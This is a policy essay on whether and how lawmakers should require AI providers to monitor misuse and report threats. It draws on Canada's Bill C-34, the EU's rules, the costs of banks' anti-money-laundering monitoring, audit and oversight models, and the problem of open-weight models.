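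A legislature could require providers to run reasonable monitoring for a few severe harms, and separately require them to report a user only after an employee has found a credible threat. A provider could not then escape the duty to report by choosing not to monitor, and it would not automatically be liable for missing one conversation.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. However, it forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

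### Canada's bill

Canada has come closest to writing a new rule in response to Tumbler Ridge. On 10 June 2026 its government introduced a bill that would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly". They would need crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, and measures to reduce harmful content, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

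British Columbia had asked for a requirement that companies report violent content to the police, but the bill does not include one. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said that the federal minister, Marc Miller, wanted guidelines on reporting instead (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The new commission could write guidance on when companies should contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). Companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis (dig.watch, *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*).

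Guidelines are probably a better choice than a law for now. Nobody has published good evidence on which conversations predict violence, and a commission can revise its guidance faster than Parliament can amend a law. But a company could ignore the guidance when it matters most. Publishing the thresholds would help, because victims' families could at least see whether a company had followed its own rules.

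The opposite worry is that companies will report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3% of gross global revenue, give companies a strong incentive to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The bill's lack of a reporting duty weakens this argument, but a company that doesn't know what "responsibly" means may still decide that calling the police is the easiest way to look responsible.

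AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026) reports that the bill was at first reading when Parliament adjourned for the summer. Courts may create a duty in the meantime. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations (NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026)). If a court accepted that argument, it would have to set a threshold for alerting the police from the facts of one terrible case whose outcome is already known.

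### What banks' monitoring has cost

Banks have decades of experience with a legal duty to look for misuse by their own customers. Their services usually work perfectly for money launderers, who want the right sum to reach the right account. American banks have to do the following:

1. **Identify the customer.** The bank verifies who is opening the account.
2. **Monitor transactions.** Software flags unusual patterns, such as many cash deposits just below a reporting limit.
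3. **Investigate.** Employees decide whether there is an innocent explanation.
4. **Report.** The bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, whose database investigators can search. The bank may not tell the customer about the report.

Supervisors check that banks do this. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that it had not monitored 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. A duty to monitor therefore does not guarantee monitoring, although other banks presumably noticed the size of the penalty.

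FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. The best figures on what happens before and after a report come from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks.

| Figures for 2017 | |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | Over 640,000 |
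| Reports that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement | 4% at the median bank with records |
| Staff employed on compliance | Over 14,000 |
| Spending | About $2.4 billion |

The banks dismissed about 96% of their alerts. If 4% of all the reports led to a follow-up, about 25,600 did, or one for every 625 alerts. The spending was about $3,750 per report and $94,000 per report with a follow-up, though the money also paid for other duties, such as reporting large cash transactions and enforcing sanctions.

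These figures make the system look worse than it is. Bankers have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and police can use a report without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 study, and more than 72% said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report that nobody follows up may still be accurate, and may contain an address that an investigator needs years later.

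It is much less clear whether the anti-money-laundering system reduces crime. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimates that the authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what they recover. Estimates of criminal income are very rough, and the amount recovered doesn't reflect crimes that people gave up because they couldn't hide the proceeds. But after half a century, its supporters ought to have better evidence that the system works.

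Penalties explain some of the volume. Let q be the probability that a customer is guilty and the authorities later punish the bank for staying silent, F the fine, and k the cost of filing a report. A bank that only wants to save money files a report whenever

q·F > k

If a report costs a bank $4,000 and the fine for failing to report is $40 million, the bank saves money on average by reporting any customer with more than a one in 10,000 chance of leading to that fine. If the fine rises to $400 million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers, because the bank doesn't suffer it. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) similarly argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that excessive fines lead banks to file so many reports that the authorities can no longer identify the important ones.

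An AI provider would face the same incentive, and its mistakes could do more harm. Most bank reports go into a database, but a report of planned violence can bring armed police to someone's home. Conversations also reveal more than payments and are harder to interpret. A sensible law would therefore punish a provider for failing to run a reasonable monitoring system, but not for each dangerous user it missed. It would also require the police to tell providers which reports were useful, so that reviewers could learn from their mistakes.

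### Who would watch, and who would check them

Most proposals for regulating misuse fit into five types, which would give different people access to different information.

| Proposal | Who would watch | What they would see | Who would check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity checks for risky capabilities** | The provider, or a company it hires | Names and credentials of users who want those capabilities | A data protection authority |
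| **Mandatory misuse reporting** | The provider, with a regulator receiving the reports | The provider sees conversations, and the regulator sees incidents and statistics | The regulator, if it can inspect the provider's records |
| **A shared incident body** | Staff of an independent organisation | Incidents and warning signs from many companies | Its board, and a regulator |
| **Independent audits** | Auditors | Monitors, thresholds, and samples of flags and decisions | Whoever licenses the auditors |
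| **Government access to usage data** | Officials | Anything from monthly totals to private conversations | Courts and legislatures |

Identity checks are attractive for the few capabilities that could help cause mass casualties, because hardly anyone needs those capabilities. A toxicologist who proves where she works might also be wrongly flagged less often. The EU's code lists access for vetted users as a possible safeguard, and Gardhouse and colleagues find restricted access somewhat more promising than filters. But they note that restricting access gives a company leverage only until it grants access. Identity checks would also not stop stalkers, who can pass them with their real names and credit cards.

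Mandatory misuse reporting can mean that a company reports individual users to the police, or that it reports to a regulator how well its monitoring performs. The second policy is much less intrusive, because a regulator could require estimates of recall, the number of appeals and the number of referrals by country without receiving any conversations. Companies would have to use the same definitions, or the figures would be as hard to compare as the current ones.

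Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties, which gives them a reason to be honest. A similar shared body for AI could notice a scam operation that uses five companies' models when each company sees only a fifth of it. Because AI companies would be reporting their customers, whereas pilots mostly report themselves, the body should remove personal details by default and let companies exchange account information only under strict rules.

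Audits are the most useful check on a provider's own claims if auditors test the monitoring, for instance with planted cases of misuse, instead of just reading the policy. Usually the company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient. A regulator could remove most of that incentive by assigning auditors and charging the company.

Government access to usage data is the most dangerous of the five, though not in every form. The AI Office can already demand information and test models, and Canada's commission would have data access rights and could carry out audits and inspections. These powers can help officials check whether a company is telling the truth. Routine access to conversations would be more dangerous, because it would give the state a record of what millions of people ask in private. A future government could search that record for the organisers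 of a protest, which is one of the misuses that monitoring should prevent.

A good starting point would be a legal duty to monitor for a short list of severe harms, with annual audits and published statistics. Legislators could also require identity checks for a few capabilities. They should let courts decide case by case whether to grant access to conversations.

### Privacy, small firms and open-weight models

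Privacy campaigners can object that any duty to monitor will expand. A law that starts with biological weapons may later cover drug use or insults to officials, and the monitoring software will already be running. This is a serious risk, particularly where courts are weak. But leaving monitoring to providers does not protect users from it, because a provider can widen its monitoring by changing its terms. A statute could limit both what companies must look for and what they may look for, set a date for deleting records, and require a new vote before either limit is widened.

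American legislators would also have to deal with the Fourth Amendment. They might reduce the problem by requiring providers to stop their own systems from helping with an attack, but not to collect evidence for the police. A provider could meet that duty by blocking requests and closing accounts. Reports to the police would still require a credible threat, and courts would have to decide whether the evidence was usable.

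Small firms object instead to the fixed costs of monitoring, since a company needs software, reviewers and a lawyer even if it has few customers. Among 11 banks the GAO examined, complying with anti-money-laundering rules took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest in 2018, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. If a basic AI monitoring team costs $1 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $5 million.

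Legislators have exempted smaller companies or asked less of them. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the EU's code lets small and medium-sized companies provide less detail in some reports. This protects competition, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company can run a powerful downloaded model for anyone who pays, and people banned elsewhere will look for such a company. It would make more sense to base the duty on what the model can do and how many people use it, and to let small firms buy monitoring from a shared service.

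A duty to monitor is hardest to assign for open-weight models, because there may be nobody to hold responsible for monitoring them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report, in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Strict rules for companies that can monitor could therefore push the worst users towards models that nobody monitors, while ordinary users are still monitored.

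That argument is a reason to regulate open-weight models differently, but a weak reason to give up monitoring elsewhere. Many people who misuse AI are impatient or unskilled and will use whatever product is most convenient. A duty to monitor could also cover companies that host open-weight models. For models that people run on their own computers, the developer has to act before release. Bengio and colleagues report that making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge can fail after further training on fewer than 100 examples, while removing harmful material from the training data seems to be more durable. If a developer can't make a dangerous model safe this way, regulators could require it to keep the weights private and offer access only through a monitored service.
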